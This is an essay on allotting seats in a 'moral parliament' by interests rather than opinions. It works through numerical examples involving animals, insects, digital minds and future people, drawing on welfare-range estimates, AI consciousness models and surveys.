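Tännsjö, in *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation Model* (2007), sets out an argument that he thinks many writers have been trying to avoid. The all affected principle says that everyone affected by a decision should take part in it, but political decisions affect future people, who cannot take part, so the principle requires the impossible. He doesn't think including as many of the affected people as possible solves this, because it would bias the decision towards those who happen to be available, and those left out may have the most at stake. He says it might be better to include none of the people affected.

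Tännsjö's own solution is to deny that political decisions affect people in the distant future. A major policy changes who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few generations it will have changed who exists. If someone born into a world polluted by nuclear waste has a life worth living, the waste has not made them worse off, because they would never have existed under a cleaner policy. Tännsjö still thinks leaving the waste is wrong, but he thinks voters should avoid it because they are looking for the morally correct policy, not because anyone in the future is owed a share of power.

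Arrhenius argues instead that future people can take part. In a paper for *Studies on Climate Ethics and Future Generations*, edited by Roussos and Bowman (2021), he gives each of them an imaginary "guardian angel", a proxy who votes for whatever is best for that person, with a weight equal to that person's stake. Tännsjö had already dismissed reserved seats for posterity, arguing that future people cannot hold their representatives to account. That is a serious practical problem, but infants cannot hold anyone to account either, and few people conclude that their interests should carry no weight. The proxy reply therefore seems the better one, though it leaves unclear how a guardian angel should vote when the decision determines whether the person it represents will exist.

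The two philosophers agree that if every being has an angel to represent it, with votes in proportion to its stakes, and if coming into existence can be a benefit, the assembly will rank policies as total utilitarianism does, by the sum of everyone's welfare. Tännsjö, who is a utilitarian, notes that the assembly would fully match total utilitarianism only if sentient animals had representatives too. He doesn't object to the result but expects many people would.

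### Nine hundred animals

In a parliament, interest weighting needs a number for each group. The simplest formula multiplies four:

weight = number of beings × probability that they are sentient × welfare range × fraction of their welfare affected

The welfare range is the distance between the best and worst states a being can experience, with the human range set at 1. The last term is the part of that range that depends on the decision. A group's share of the seats is its weight divided by the total weight of all groups.

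Take the 100 people from the hen example and add 900 animals.

| | Number | Probability of sentience | Welfare range | Fraction affected | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| Animals | 900 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1 | 216 |

The animals have 216 of the 316 units, or 68% of the seats. If their welfare range is 0.03 instead of 0.3, they have 21.6 of 121.6 units, or 18%. A tenfold disagreement about one input can therefore determine whether the animals hold a majority.

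Opinion weighting gave 17 seats to the view that counts animals, close to the 18% held for the animals themselves. But the 17 delegates represent a moral theory that also counts people, so they may give up some of the hens' interests to gain something for people. Delegates who hold seats for the animals have no other group to bargain for. If the 17 delegates divided their effort between animals and people in the ratio 216 to 100, the animals would get the equivalent of fewer than 12 delegates' effort.

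The two shares also change for different reasons. If the ten enthusiasts lose interest, the opinion share falls from 17 seats to 10, while the interest share stays the same. If the farm shrinks from 900 animals to 85, the interest share drops from 68% to 17%, but the opinion share doesn't change, and it wouldn't change if the farm grew to nine million animals.

So far everyone's whole welfare has been at stake, which is rare. Brighouse and Fleurbaey insist on measuring stakes separately for each pair of options. Suppose a ban on cages affects half of each hen's welfare range but only 2% of each person's, through the price of eggs. The people then have 2 units and the hens 108, which is 98% of the vote. Even with the lower welfare range, the hens have 10.8 units and 84% of the vote. They have no vote on the tax surplus, which doesn't affect them. The 17 delegates had to give up their say on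 the surplus to win on cages. Delegates for the hens would have no say on the surplus to give up, but they would have little need to trade because they would already hold most of the votes on cages.

### The moral view inside the formula

The formula above assumes that a given amount of welfare counts the same in an animal as in a human, which is a moral view. *Fairness Judgments About Animals* (Espinosa and Treich, 2025) separates two numbers. The first is how much welfare an animal is capable of, which the paper treats as an empirical question. The second is how much a given amount of welfare should count when an animal has it rather than a human, which is a moral question. The formula includes the first number as the welfare range and implicitly sets the second to 1.

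Many people would set it lower. On Shelly Kagan's hierarchical view, an animal's interest counts for less than the same interest in a human. If the discount were a quarter, as it was for the canaries in the mineshaft on Kagan's view, the animals would have 54 units and 35% of the seats. Other moral choices include whether a painless death takes anything from a hen, and whether the worst-off should get extra weight, which the theorem allows and which would help animals in cages.

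Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept all this. They say that a theory of justice should define the stakes, because votes weighted by any other measure would sometimes work against justice. Arrhenius likewise thinks that theorists should settle what counts as a relevant effect by argument, not by a vote, just as utilitarians don't ask the public to vote on what well-being is. This position is reasonable for someone constructing an ideal of democracy, but it is much less useful in a moral parliament, which people need only when they don't know which theory is right. If they knew which theory of justice to use for the weights, they could follow it directly.

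Defenders of interest weighting can correctly answer that the humans-only list also rests on a moral choice, as Seth Baum argued about every such list. After that choice, though, the members' own credences determine the shares, whereas under interest weighting someone else's moral view determines them throughout. One response is to let the members choose the moral weight. In the population of 100, the average credence in the view that counts animals is 0.17, and if that view gives animals full weight while the others give them none, the expected moral weight is 0.17. The animals then have 36.7 units, or 27% of the seats. Their share still grows with their numbers, but it again depends on people's moral views about them.

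### Ten million insects

A moral parliament gives seats by credence partly to prevent an improbable theory with enormous stakes, like the one about insects that worried Newberry and Ord, from dominating its decisions. Interest weighting multiplies probability by stakes, so such a theory could dominate again.

If ten million insects join the 100 people and 900 animals, each with a 10% probability of sentience and a welfare range of 0.001, all of it at stake, the insects have 1,000 units, or 76% of the seats. The animals have 16% and the people 8%. Even if critics are right that 10% is far too high and the probability is only one in ten thousand, ten billion insects would have the same share, and the world contains many more than that.

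Someone who trusts the numbers won't see this as a fault. If insects really have that much at stake, a parliament that ignores them makes the same mistake as the referendum on the bomb. But the result depends on small probabilities and tiny welfare ranges, which are the numbers people are least able to estimate.

The choice of voting rule can limit the insects' power. Under weighted majority rule, which Brighouse and Fleurbaey's theorem assumes, the insects' delegates would win every motion on which they agreed. Under proportional chances, the people would keep an 8% chance of getting their way on each motion and could bargain with it. A designer could also compress the weights, for instance by taking square roots, which would give the insects 56% of the seats, the animals 26% and the people 18%. But splitting a group in two would then increase its share. If the 900 animals were counted as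 two breeds of 450, they would have 33% of the seats. Kira faced a similar problem when she tried to follow her most probable theory. A cap on the insects' seats would avoid this problem, but someone would have to justify setting it at, say, 10% rather than 30%.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey consider a related complaint, that if stakes were measured so precisely, nobody would need to vote. They reply that officials may know roughly how much a decision matters to people without knowing which option they prefer, so officials still learn something from the vote. This is a good answer for adult humans, but it doesn't work for hens or insects, because a proxy has to work out both how much they have at stake and which option is better for them. The vote then only adds up estimates that have already been made.

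### Views that serve nobody's interests

Some moral views do not concern anyone's welfare, so they get no seats when only interests count. One such view, No Pork, forbids eating pork even if no animal suffers. Others value great art or knowledge for their own sake, or value an ecosystem apart from the creatures in it. An ecosystem such as a wetland has no welfare range, so it gets zero weight whatever its size.

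One could try to readmit these views by counting them as interests of the people who hold them. Brighouse and Fleurbaey count being recognised as a moral agent among a person's basic interests, and a cook with a religious objection to pork has something at stake if an employer orders her to prepare it. But this protects only the cook, whereas she believes that nobody should eat pork, for reasons other than her own discomfort. If the parliament gave her votes because it upsets her that others eat pork, it would be acting on the sort of nosy preference that Arrhenius wants to exclude.

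The loss is serious if the parliament is meant to help people act well when they are unsure what is right. Arrhenius notes that the all-affected principle suits people who see democracy as a fair way to share power. People who value democracy because it tends to find right answers would instead choose members who are likely to judge correctly. A hen has a great deal at stake in a vote on cages but can't judge ethical questions, while some people with nothing at stake may judge them very well.

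### Giving seats to both

A mixed parliament would keep both kinds of delegate:

share = λ × interest share + (1 − λ) × opinion share

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1 that says how much of the parliament to allot by interests. With λ at one half, and the higher welfare range, 100 seats divide like this:

| Delegates for | By interests alone | By opinions alone | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The animals | 68 | 0 | 34 |
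| The people | 32 | 0 | 16 |
| The view that counts animals and people | 0 | 17 | 8.5 |
| Views that ignore animals | 0 | 83 | 41.5 |

The value of λ matters only if the two shares differ greatly. With a welfare range of 0.3, each increase of 0.1 in λ moves about five seats to the animals' side, but with a range of 0.03, the same increase moves hardly any.

An obvious complaint is that the animals count twice, once through their own delegates and once through the people who care about them. An example in Barta (2024), *A Case for Thinking of the Children*, shows how this happens. Adam and Eve live on an island with their young son Seth and a selfish stranger, Narcissus. If only adults vote and each gives a quarter of a vote to Seth's interests, all four have the equivalent of three quarters of a vote. But if Narcissus refuses, he keeps a whole vote, Seth has half, and the parents have three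 quarters each. Barta's solution is to give Seth a vote of his own, which Eve casts for him, so that everyone has one. But if Adam and Eve each still give him a quarter of their own vote, out of habit or love, Seth has one and a half votes, twice as much as either of his parents.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made the same complaint about utilitarian arguments for public policy. If a town is choosing between a swimming pool and a theatre, and people who never swim support the pool because they admire swimmers, each swimmer benefits from other people's preferences as well as their own. Dworkin called preferences about what other people should have "external", and thought a fair calculation should leave them out. The economist John Harsanyi first wanted to exclude only hostile preferences, such as those based on sadism or envy, but later excluded all preferences about other people's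 lives, including kind ones.

In a moral parliament, this remedy would remove almost everything the delegates care about. Without their concern for others, Kira's Human Welfare, Vertebrate Welfare and Animal Welfare delegates would care only about her dinner, and No Pork would become a rule about what Kira herself may eat. If everyone's moral views were cut down like this, the half of the parliament reserved for opinions would go to delegates for people's own interests, which already have 16 seats in the other half. People would have 66 seats and the animals 34. People's interests would then be counted twice, the same problem the remedy was meant to fix for animals. The only way to avoid this is to set λ to 1, which leaves no seats for moral opinions.

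People's interests already count twice in the mixed parliament before anyone applies the remedy. Sixteen delegates represent those interests directly, and most of the 41.5 seats for views that ignore animals will go to theories about human welfare. Animals look like a special case only because it's unusual for them to count at all. And because the mix is an average, it can never give the animals' side more than the larger of its two separate shares. The animals' delegates and their human sympathisers have about 43 seats, well short of that larger share of 68.

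Dworkin's rule may not apply to credences, because he was objecting to adding up how far people get what they want. Kira's 10% credence in Animal Welfare is a judgement about what is true, and she could hold it while wishing it were false. It would be odd to discard her judgement that pigs matter just because pigs' interests already have delegates. It does seem unfair, though, that a dog and a hen with the same interests would be treated differently. They would get the same number of delegates from the interest half, but the dog would have many more supporters in the opinion half.

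A designer could avoid that by giving opinions and interests different roles. Arrhenius notes that influence can be a vote, a veto or a right to make proposals. In the version that gave animals 27%, people's moral views set the weights and the seats then represented the interests of the people and animals, so each being's interests counted only once. But if a single moral weight covered all species, views about duties and ecosystems would still have no seats. If people instead chose a weight for each species, the dog would probably come out ahead again.

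### The same dispute in welfare economics

Economists face this problem whenever they compare the costs and benefits of a policy that affects animals. They usually assume that only human well-being counts for its own sake, so a hen's suffering matters only if it bothers people. Treich's 2025 book on animals and economics has a part called *The Direct Approach*, in which animals' welfare counts in itself, and another called *The Indirect Approach*.

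The indirect approach is already in official use. According to Sentient Media, the UK government is assessing farm policies with a framework that values better treatment of animals by what it is worth to consumers. The framework values reducing lameness in dairy cattle at £1.66 billion and ending the use of farrowing crates, which confine sows around the time they give birth, at £1.39 billion. If consumers stopped caring about sows, the second figure would fall to zero, even though conditions in the crates would be the same.

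Johansson-Stenman (2018) questioned the standard assumption in *Animal Welfare and Social Decisions* and surveyed the Swedish public about it. Respondents considered a human and an animal, such as a cow, suffering equally, and said how much weight the animal's suffering should have in public decisions. Espinosa and Treich put the same question to a French sample in July 2023.

| Weight for the animal's suffering | Sweden (1,072 people) | France (1,526 people) |
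|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 3.4% |
| Only if it makes people suffer | 3.2% | 3.6% |
| Much less than for a human | 13.2% | 12.3% |
| Somewhat less | 30.3% | 17.6% |
| Equal | 49.3% | 41.6% |
| More than for a human | 3.2% | 21.6% |

In both countries more than nine people in ten rejected the standard assumption, and more than half wanted to give the animal at least equal weight. The Swedish answers may be quite old, since Aronsson and Johansson-Stenman (2011) described a survey of this kind in a working paper with the same title. The two surveys agree, which suggests that these views are not short-lived.

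Opinion weighting would help animals a great deal if these answers were people's real moral views, and the population that gave their view only 17 seats would be far too pessimistic. But people in the same two countries raise and eat large numbers of farmed animals. Espinosa and Treich find it implausible that a fifth of French people would give a cow's suffering more weight than equal suffering in a human. They suggest that some respondents were expressing strong concern for animals without meaning the answer literally, and that others may have wanted to give a respectable answer. People who ate more animal products also gave animals less weight. A designer who read these respondents' questionnaires would assign them different credences than one who looked at what they buy, as with the fast-driving environmentalist in Baum's example.

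The French survey also asked whether a society that had decided to count animals' suffering directly should count people's distress about that suffering too, such as the unhappiness of owners whose dogs are in pain. Although the survey mentioned the objection that this would be like counting the animal's suffering twice, 82.8% wanted to count both.

Economists have usually disagreed with them, because double counting can greatly inflate a benefit. Suppose a reform gives a hen 10 units of welfare, and each of 100 people gains 0.05 units for every unit the hen gains. The people's gains add up to 50, so counting them makes the total benefit six times as large as the hen's own gain, and most of it depends on how many sympathetic people have heard about the hen. Espinosa and Treich take this objection seriously, and ask why an animal that people happen to love should get more protection than one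 they do not. But they also point out that the distress is real, so an economist who leaves it out is ignoring some of the welfare in society. Another standard objection is that the sums can behave strangely when concern runs in both directions. This has less force for animals, because few animals apart from some pets care how humans are doing.

The case against relying on indirect concern alone is much stronger. *Animals and Social Welfare* assesses twenty policy proposals for wild, domestic, farmed and laboratory animals. Espinosa estimated how much each policy would benefit the animals, based on the basic freedoms it would protect and a weight for each species, and compared this with how much French people would pay for it. The proposals were popular, but willingness to pay was a poor guide to how much they would help the animals. Espinosa concludes that governments should value animals'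 welfare for its own sake. Sympathetic delegates in a parliament could likewise use their votes on the reform that appeals most to people when another would help the animals more.

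## Estimating how much each being has at stake

The welfare ranges of 0.3 and 0.03, which gave the 900 animals either 68% or 18% of the seats, were round numbers chosen for an example. To weight interests in practice, a parliament would need estimates of how likely each being is to feel anything, how intensely it can feel, and how much of that capacity a decision affects. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, has published figures for farmed animals and, more recently, for AI systems.

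### From a hen's behaviour to a probability

A being is conscious if it has any experiences, and sentient if some of them feel good or bad. No instrument can detect either, so researchers list traits that seem connected with feeling, check which of them an animal has, and decide how much each trait should count.

Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026), in *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, use Bayesian arithmetic to estimate the probability that chickens are conscious. They start with a prior, the probability before considering the evidence, of one in six, or odds of 1 to 5. They estimate that the evidence is 4.6 times as likely if chickens are conscious as if they are not. Multiplying the odds by 4.6 gives 0.92 to 1, or a probability of about 48%. A prior of 90% would instead give about 98%. Two people who agree on the evidence about chickens can therefore still want to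 give them very different numbers of seats.

*Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions* describes the simulations Rethink Priorities used for farmed animals. They covered eighteen organisms and several models of sentience, and repeated the calculation many times with random draws for the uncertain inputs to produce a distribution of results. The researchers treated missing research as evidence against sentience. Even so, Rethink Priorities' *Welfare Range Estimates* finds no good argument for a credence below 30% that adult pigs, chickens, carp and salmon are sentient, or below 1% for the invertebrates it studied, including bees, black soldier flies and silkworms. A critic who gives insects a one in ten thousand chance of being sentient would have to justify being so confident that they aren't.

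### Thirteen theories and a chatbot

The Digital Consciousness Model applies the same arithmetic to AI systems. It starts with 206 indicators, such as being made of carbon compounds, representing oneself differently from other things, or solving unfamiliar visual puzzles. These are evidence for 20 broader features, including intelligence, self-modelling and similarity to living organisms.

The features then count for or against consciousness according to 13 "stances". Some are scientific theories, like global workspace theory, which links consciousness to a central store that broadcasts information to many specialised processes. Others are looser, like the attitude that something is probably conscious if talking to it feels like talking to a person. For each feature a stance treats as relevant, Shiller and colleagues specified how much more common it is in conscious systems than in unconscious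 ones, and how rare it is in unconscious ones. A feature rated highest on both multiplies the odds of consciousness by about 45 if present and by about 0.1 if absent.

Sixteen experts judged how likely the large language models of 2024, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, were to have the indicators, though only six experts answered every question. Two experts did the same for chickens, and the authors filled in the answers for humans. Thirteen specialists in consciousness rated how plausible the stances were, and those ratings set the weights in the final average.

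| | Lowest stance | Highest stance | Weighted average | Evidence multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 language models | 0.02 | 0.57 | 0.08 | 0.43 |
| Chickens | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.49 | 4.6 |
| Humans | 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 28 |

The evidence counted against the language models overall, but it raised their probability on four of the 13 stances, including the one about seeming like a person. A chatbot does not score highly on those four just by holding a conversation, since ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that followed fixed scripts, scored no higher than 0.03 on any of the 13.

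Shiller and colleagues warn against concluding that these language models had an 8% chance of being conscious. They chose the prior of one in six partly because it makes differences between systems easy to see, and they have more confidence in the ranking of the systems, and in the direction and strength of the evidence for each, than in the probabilities themselves. The model also treats related indicators as independent, so it may count the same ability twice. In a discussion under *If AIs are conscious, then they likely deserve moral consideration*, someone replying on the team's behalf warned against putting the results straight into a rough cost-benefit calculation, and added that a conscious AI might still have no experiences that matter much for how people should treat it. The model also doesn't estimate welfare ranges, which are needed to convert a probability of consciousness into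 seats.

The weighted average works much like Kira's parliament, but with theories of consciousness in place of ethical theories. Shiller and colleagues suggest that future versions could take the weights from the American public or from decision-makers at AI companies. Executives who set the weights could take seats away from their own products by favouring biological theories, without disputing any facts about the systems.

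*From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026), a later exercise, shows how much the weights can matter. It sorts theories of consciousness into five levels, according to whether they concern a system's behaviour, its computations, its physical causal structure, its regulation of a living body, or its dealings with an environment. With equal weight on each level, an optimist's reading of the evidence about current language models gives a probability of 0.40 that they are conscious, and a sceptic's gives 0.005. Putting 80% of the weight on behaviour and computation raises the optimist's figure to 0.79, while putting it on bodies and environments lowers the figure to 0.10. Chandaria and colleagues made up these readings to show how the method responds, so 0.005 to 0.79 is not a measured range. The exercise is also not an independent check on the earlier model, because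 Muñoz Morán worked on both and it uses the earlier model's ratings of the evidence.

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults in May 2024. The researchers' median probability that some AI system already had subjective experience was 1%, rising to 25% by 2034 and 70% by 2100. The public's medians for the same dates were 5%, 30% and 60%. The researchers' mean for 2024 was 12%, because a minority gave high answers. A parliament that averages credences would use the mean, and so give AI systems twelve times the weight they would get if it used the median.

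*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 experts in early 2025. Their median estimate was a 90% chance that digital minds are possible in principle. But in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), about half of both AI practitioners and the public strongly rejected the idea that AI models are or will become capable of thought and consciousness. Of the practitioners, 42% strongly rejected the idea that AI will ever need protections like human rights.

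### Measuring a welfare range

Rethink Priorities' procedure for estimating welfare ranges starts from hedonism, the theory that a being's welfare consists entirely of its pleasant and unpleasant experiences, so a being's welfare range depends on how intense those experiences can get. Nobody can measure that intensity directly, so Rethink Priorities asked what pleasure and pain evolved to do. Pleasure and pain may mark things as important, give an animal a common scale for comparing options, or help it learn.

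The researchers then listed more than 100 traits that might vary with those functions, such as parental care, having a concept of oneself, and reversal learning, in which an animal stops doing something that used to earn a reward and switches to something else. They searched the scientific literature for evidence of each trait in eleven farmed species and combined the findings in several models. They left out a model that favoured equality between species because critics could accuse them of biasing the results. They also partly adjusted for the possibility that some animals experience more moments per second than humans do, and lowered the results to allow for the chance that the animal is not sentient.

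| | Median | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.515 | 0.005 to 1.031 |
| Chickens | 0.332 | 0.002 to 0.869 |
| Octopuses | 0.213 | 0.004 to 1.471 |
| Carp | 0.089 | 0 to 0.568 |
| Bees | 0.071 | 0 to 0.461 |
| Salmon | 0.056 | 0 to 0.513 |
| Shrimp | 0.031 | 0 to 1.149 |
| Black soldier flies | 0.013 | 0 to 0.196 |

A human has a range of 1. The figures already include the probability of sentience, so they replace two terms of the interest formula. Multiplying by that probability again would count it twice.

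Someone still has to estimate the fraction of welfare affected. Rethink Priorities gives the example of a hen in a conventional cage who is half as badly off as she could be, and a hen in a cage-free barn who is a quarter as badly off as she could be. If a hen's best and worst states are equally far from neutral, moving her from the cage to the barn improves her welfare by one eighth of her whole range. Suppose all 900 animals are hens and, as before, a ban on cages affects 2% of each person's range.

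| Estimate for chickens | Hens' share if everyone's whole welfare is at stake | Hens' share of the vote on cages |
|---|---|---|
| Low (0.002) | 2% | 10% |
| Median (0.332) | 75% | 95% |
| High (0.869) | 89% | 98% |

The low estimate turns the hens from a large majority into a small minority, while the high one makes little difference. Their share therefore depends mostly on whether they feel very little, if anything, and hardly at all on whether their pains are a third as intense as a human's or nearly as intense.

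A being's stake also depends on how its welfare range is divided between suffering and enjoyment. If a human's range is 100 points and a hen's is 10, running from −5 to 5, leaving the cage is worth 1.25 points to her. If hers runs from −9 to 1, because hens can suffer far more than they can enjoy, leaving the cage is worth 2.25 points. Her stake in the ban nearly doubles even though the size of her range stays the same.

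### Where the animal figures are weakest

Hedonism is the easiest assumption to attack. Many philosophers think that knowledge, friendship or achievement makes a life go better, apart from any pleasure it brings, and humans can have far more of these than hens can. Rethink Priorities replies that pleasure and pain are very important on most other theories too, so rejecting hedonism might cut the animal figures by about two thirds but not by much more. A cut of that size would lower the hens' welfare range from 0.332 to 0.11 and their share of the seats from 75% to 50%.

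Another objection is that the literature contains few negative results. Scientists seldom publish papers reporting that shrimp lack some ability, so the evidence may overstate what the animals can do. Rethink Priorities calls this a good objection and accepts that a discount of 25% to 50% might make sense. It rejects a discount of 90%, because people know very little about these animals and research has often found them more capable than expected. Halving the median would leave the hens with 60% of the seats. A critic who both halves it and rejects hedonism would give them 33%, so two fairly moderate doubts together would remove their majority.

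The method also lowers an animal's estimate when a trait has not been studied. Rethink Priorities suspects that this explains most of the difference between fish and land animals. Replacing 900 hens with 900 carp would reduce the animals' share of the seats from 75% to 44%, perhaps largely because fewer scientists have studied carp. The allocation therefore still depends partly on human concern, which interest weighting was meant to prevent.

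Rethink Priorities' estimates rank bees above salmon, which the organisation itself finds implausible. It kept the result because the two ranges overlap a great deal and it knew no principled way to change one of them. Some critics would rather use neuron counts, but the organisation doubts that these track intensity, and points out that some ways of using them would raise the figures for invertebrates. It concedes that scoring each trait as present or absent is crude, since a hen and a human, for example, get the same score for caring for their young.

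Nobody can independently check whether a list of traits predicts how much something hurts. Rethink Priorities calls its numbers placeholders. Assuming hedonism and sentience, it has a credence of only 0.65 that humans and the vertebrates it studied are within a factor of ten of each other. That level of confidence seems about right given how much anyone knows. Dividing the estimate for hens by ten would cut their share of the seats from 75% to 23%.

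### Minds that benefit more than people do

Some upper estimates for animals already exceed the human range, partly because a few species may experience more in each second. Digital minds could exceed it by much more. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) uses the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. The term is a politer name for Robert Nozick's "utility monster", an imaginary creature that gains so much from other people's sacrifices that utilitarianism would require sacrificing everyone to it.

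Digital minds could gain more than humans from the same resources, partly because they need only hardware and power, not food, housing or medicine. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life.

Speed also affects how much a digital mind has at stake. Computer chips switch millions of times faster than neurons fire, so Shulman and Bostrom expect that digital minds with humanlike abilities could think at least thousands of times faster than people, given enough hardware. They argue that welfare should be measured in the time a mind experiences rather than clock time. The interest formula has no term for this and would need one. Suppose a decision affects the coming year for the 100 people and for one digital mind that has a human welfare range and runs 1,000 times as fast. Even if the mind has only an 8%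 chance of being sentient, it has 80 units to the people's 100, and so gets 44% of the seats.

Engineers might also make minds that enjoy themselves more. In humans, the pleasure of eating depends on hunger, and boredom dulls most other pleasures. Evolution may have made the worst pains stronger than the best pleasures, because a few moments in a fire can prevent an animal from ever having more offspring, while no single meal matters nearly as much. A designer could make pleasures as strong as the worst pains, or create kinds of pleasure that no human brain can produce.

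If welfare consists in getting what one wants, the simplest way to create minds with high welfare is to make them want very little. Shulman and Bostrom imagine one mind that wants there to be at least fourteen stars, and another that wants somebody to press a red button at least once. Some philosophers don't think satisfying such pointless wishes adds to welfare. But a designer could also give a digital mind ordinary wishes for love, knowledge and company, and satisfy them in virtual reality using few resources.

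Each route depends on different assumptions, so a parliament could not rule out super-beneficiaries just by rejecting hedonism. Shulman and Bostrom think that ignoring such minds could be a moral catastrophe, but that naively respecting them could be a disaster for humanity. They also leave open whether some minds might have a higher moral status than humans, in which case even an equal interest would count for more, multiplying their weight again.

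### An equal say, even for a thermostat

A designer could avoid super-beneficiaries of intensity by not comparing intensities. In standard decision theory, a utility function assigns numbers to outcomes to predict what an agent will choose. Multiplying all the numbers by ten changes none of the choices, so we can't tell from choices alone whether one agent wants something more strongly than another. Methods that give everyone an "equal say" rescale each agent's numbers until all agents have the same expected influence. Under these methods, a mind that claims to want something a million times as much as Kira does gets no more expected influence than she does.

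However, the method requires only that a being have preferences, and a preference may be just whatever best explains goal-directed behaviour. By that standard, a digital thermostat prefers a room at 20 degrees. If 100 people lived in a building with 300 thermostats, the thermostats would hold three quarters of the vote on the heating. Shulman and Bostrom object that the method leaves out psychological complexity and the feelings that people normally use to judge how strongly someone wants something.

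Multiplying each being's say by its probability of sentience would leave the thermostats with almost no say, since their probability is 0.000 in the model that Chandaria and colleagues built. But it would make the problem of insects worse, because giving every sentient being an equal say in effect sets every welfare range to 1. Ten million insects with a 10% chance of sentience would then have a million units instead of 1,000, and their share would rise from 76% to more than 99%.

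Shulman and Bostrom add that powerful agents have little reason to accept an equal say if they can do better alone. Weights based on bargaining power would suit these agents and would stop super-beneficiaries from getting more than they could negotiate for themselves. But Shulman and Bostrom think this approach comes "perilously close to 'might makes right'", and it would give no weight to a hen, which has nothing to bargain with.

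### Expected values, thresholds and caps

The interest formula uses expected values, discounting each being's weight by the chance that it feels nothing, so a small change in the evidence makes only a small change in the weight. Expected values also require the mean estimate, not the median, which makes a large difference for animals like shrimp. The median for shrimp is 0.031, but there is a 5% chance that the true figure is 1.149 or more. That chance adds at least 0.057 to the mean, and the rest of the upper half of the distribution brings the mean to at least 0.07, more than twice the median.

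Using expected values also doesn't solve the problem of insects. The earlier example of ten million insects gave each one a cautious weight of 0.0001. Rethink Priorities' median for a black soldier fly is 130 times that. At that weight, ten million flies would outweigh the 100 people and 900 hens by more than 300 to 1.

A threshold would exclude beings whose probability of sentience is too low. Dreksler and colleagues asked how confident people would need to be that an AI system had subjective experience before granting it at least some moral consideration. The median answers were 65% among AI researchers and 67% among the public. Applied to animals, either threshold would exclude chickens if their probability of sentience is 49%, as Shiller and colleagues calculated, but include them if it is 98%, which follows from a prior of 90%. The choice of prior, which is close to arbitrary, would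 therefore decide whether billions of animals had any seats.

Some researchers think a realistic possibility of experience is enough to justify precautions. A 5% threshold would admit the 2024 language models on the Digital Consciousness Model's average of 8%, but not on the sceptic's 0.5%. If every being above the threshold counts in full, a language model goes from no standing to the same standing as a person when its probability of experience rises from 4% to 6%. Weighting those beings by their probability instead avoids most of that jump. A low threshold then mainly excludes things like thermostats, and would still admit ten million insects with a 10% probability each.

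A moral parliament could instead cap the stakes. If no individual could count for more than one human, the fast digital mind's 80 units would shrink to 0.08, giving it less than 0.1% of the seats. This cap wouldn't change the insects' stakes, because each insect already counts for far less than a human. Limiting their influence would require a cap on the insects as a group.

The case for such a cap depends on why people want it. If they want it because nobody can yet estimate what an insect feels, the cap should loosen as the evidence improves, and a designer could write that into the rules. If they want it to keep humans in charge, the cap would remain even if everyone agreed that the insects were suffering, and it would need the same defence as a list that includes only humans.

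## Future people and copied minds, whose numbers depend on the decision

Any rule about shares, including a cap on insects, assumes that somebody can count the beings before the vote. But many decisions, such as those on water policy or on building digital minds, help determine who will exist afterwards. The shares then depend on the outcome of the vote, which itself depends on the shares.

Seth Baum gives the example of posthumans, people so changed by technology that they no longer count as human. He cites a poll in which most Americans opposed a range of enhancement technologies. An AI that followed only the wishes of living humans might therefore never let posthumans exist. If posthumans had standing, the AI would weigh their wish to exist against living humans' wish to stay human.

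When a vote determines whether some people will ever exist, the result can seem to justify either including them or leaving them out. Say 100 people decide by simple majority whether to create 50 posthumans, and 60 of them are against it. If only the 100 vote, the plan fails by 60 to 40 and the posthumans never exist, so it seems right to have left them out. If the 50 also have proxies who vote for their existence, the plan passes by 90 to 60 and the posthumans come to exist, so it seems right to have included them.

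In other cases no list is correct. Suppose 60 of the 100 want to create 50 digital minds that would live in misery and would rather not exist. If the minds have no votes, the plan passes by 60 to 40, so they will exist and the parliament should have counted them. If they do have votes, the plan fails by 90 to 60, so the parliament has counted minds that will never exist. The parliament therefore cannot follow the seemingly neutral rule "count whoever will actually exist" in this case.

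### Rosa and the groundwater

Ordinary policies raise the same difficulty because they also change who is born, as in Tännsjö's example of nuclear waste. Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem. His analysis has been central to later work on what people owe future generations, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice*.

Suppose a country can either pump its groundwater freely for 50 years or ration it. It pumps freely, and in 2200 a woman called Rosa is born in a region where the wells are dry. Her life is hard but worth living. Her great-grandparents met on a farm that could not have opened under rationing, so rationing would have meant that Rosa never existed. Other people would have existed instead, with better lives, so it is hard to name anyone the pumping made worse off.

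This weakens any claim that Rosa is "affected", and so her claim to a stake under interest weighting. Suppose Rosa's life would be worth 40, and that rationing would instead lead to the birth of Idris, whose life would be worth 70. If nobody can compare existing with never existing, neither of them has a stake, and only the interests of people who would be born under both policies count. If never existing counts as zero, Rosa has a stake of 40 in favour of pumping, so her guardian angel, the imaginary proxy that Arrhenius gives to every future person, ought to vote for pumping even though it leaves the wells dry. Idris's angel would outvote hers by 70 to 40, but only in a parliament that seats people who may never live.

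Tännsjö imagines a choice between two policies. One leads to 10 billion very happy people, and the other leads to 11 billion different people whose lives are barely worth living. If only those who come to exist have representatives, the representatives will approve of whichever policy the parliament picks. If all the possible people have one vote each, the 11 billion win. If votes are instead proportional to stakes, and the happy lives are worth 80 each and the others 1, the happy group wins by 800 billion to 11 billion. But a trillion people with lives worth 1 would outvote the happy group. Parfit called this sort of result the repugnant conclusion. Tännsjö accepts it in ethics, but he thinks that by this point the talk of representation has become too fanciful to be useful.

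Political theorists have met the same problem. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* argues that the only coherent reading of the principle is Robert Goodin's expansive one, which gives a say to everyone a decision might possibly affect. The paper adds that on this reading the principle can no longer set the boundaries of a voting group, which is what people wanted it for.

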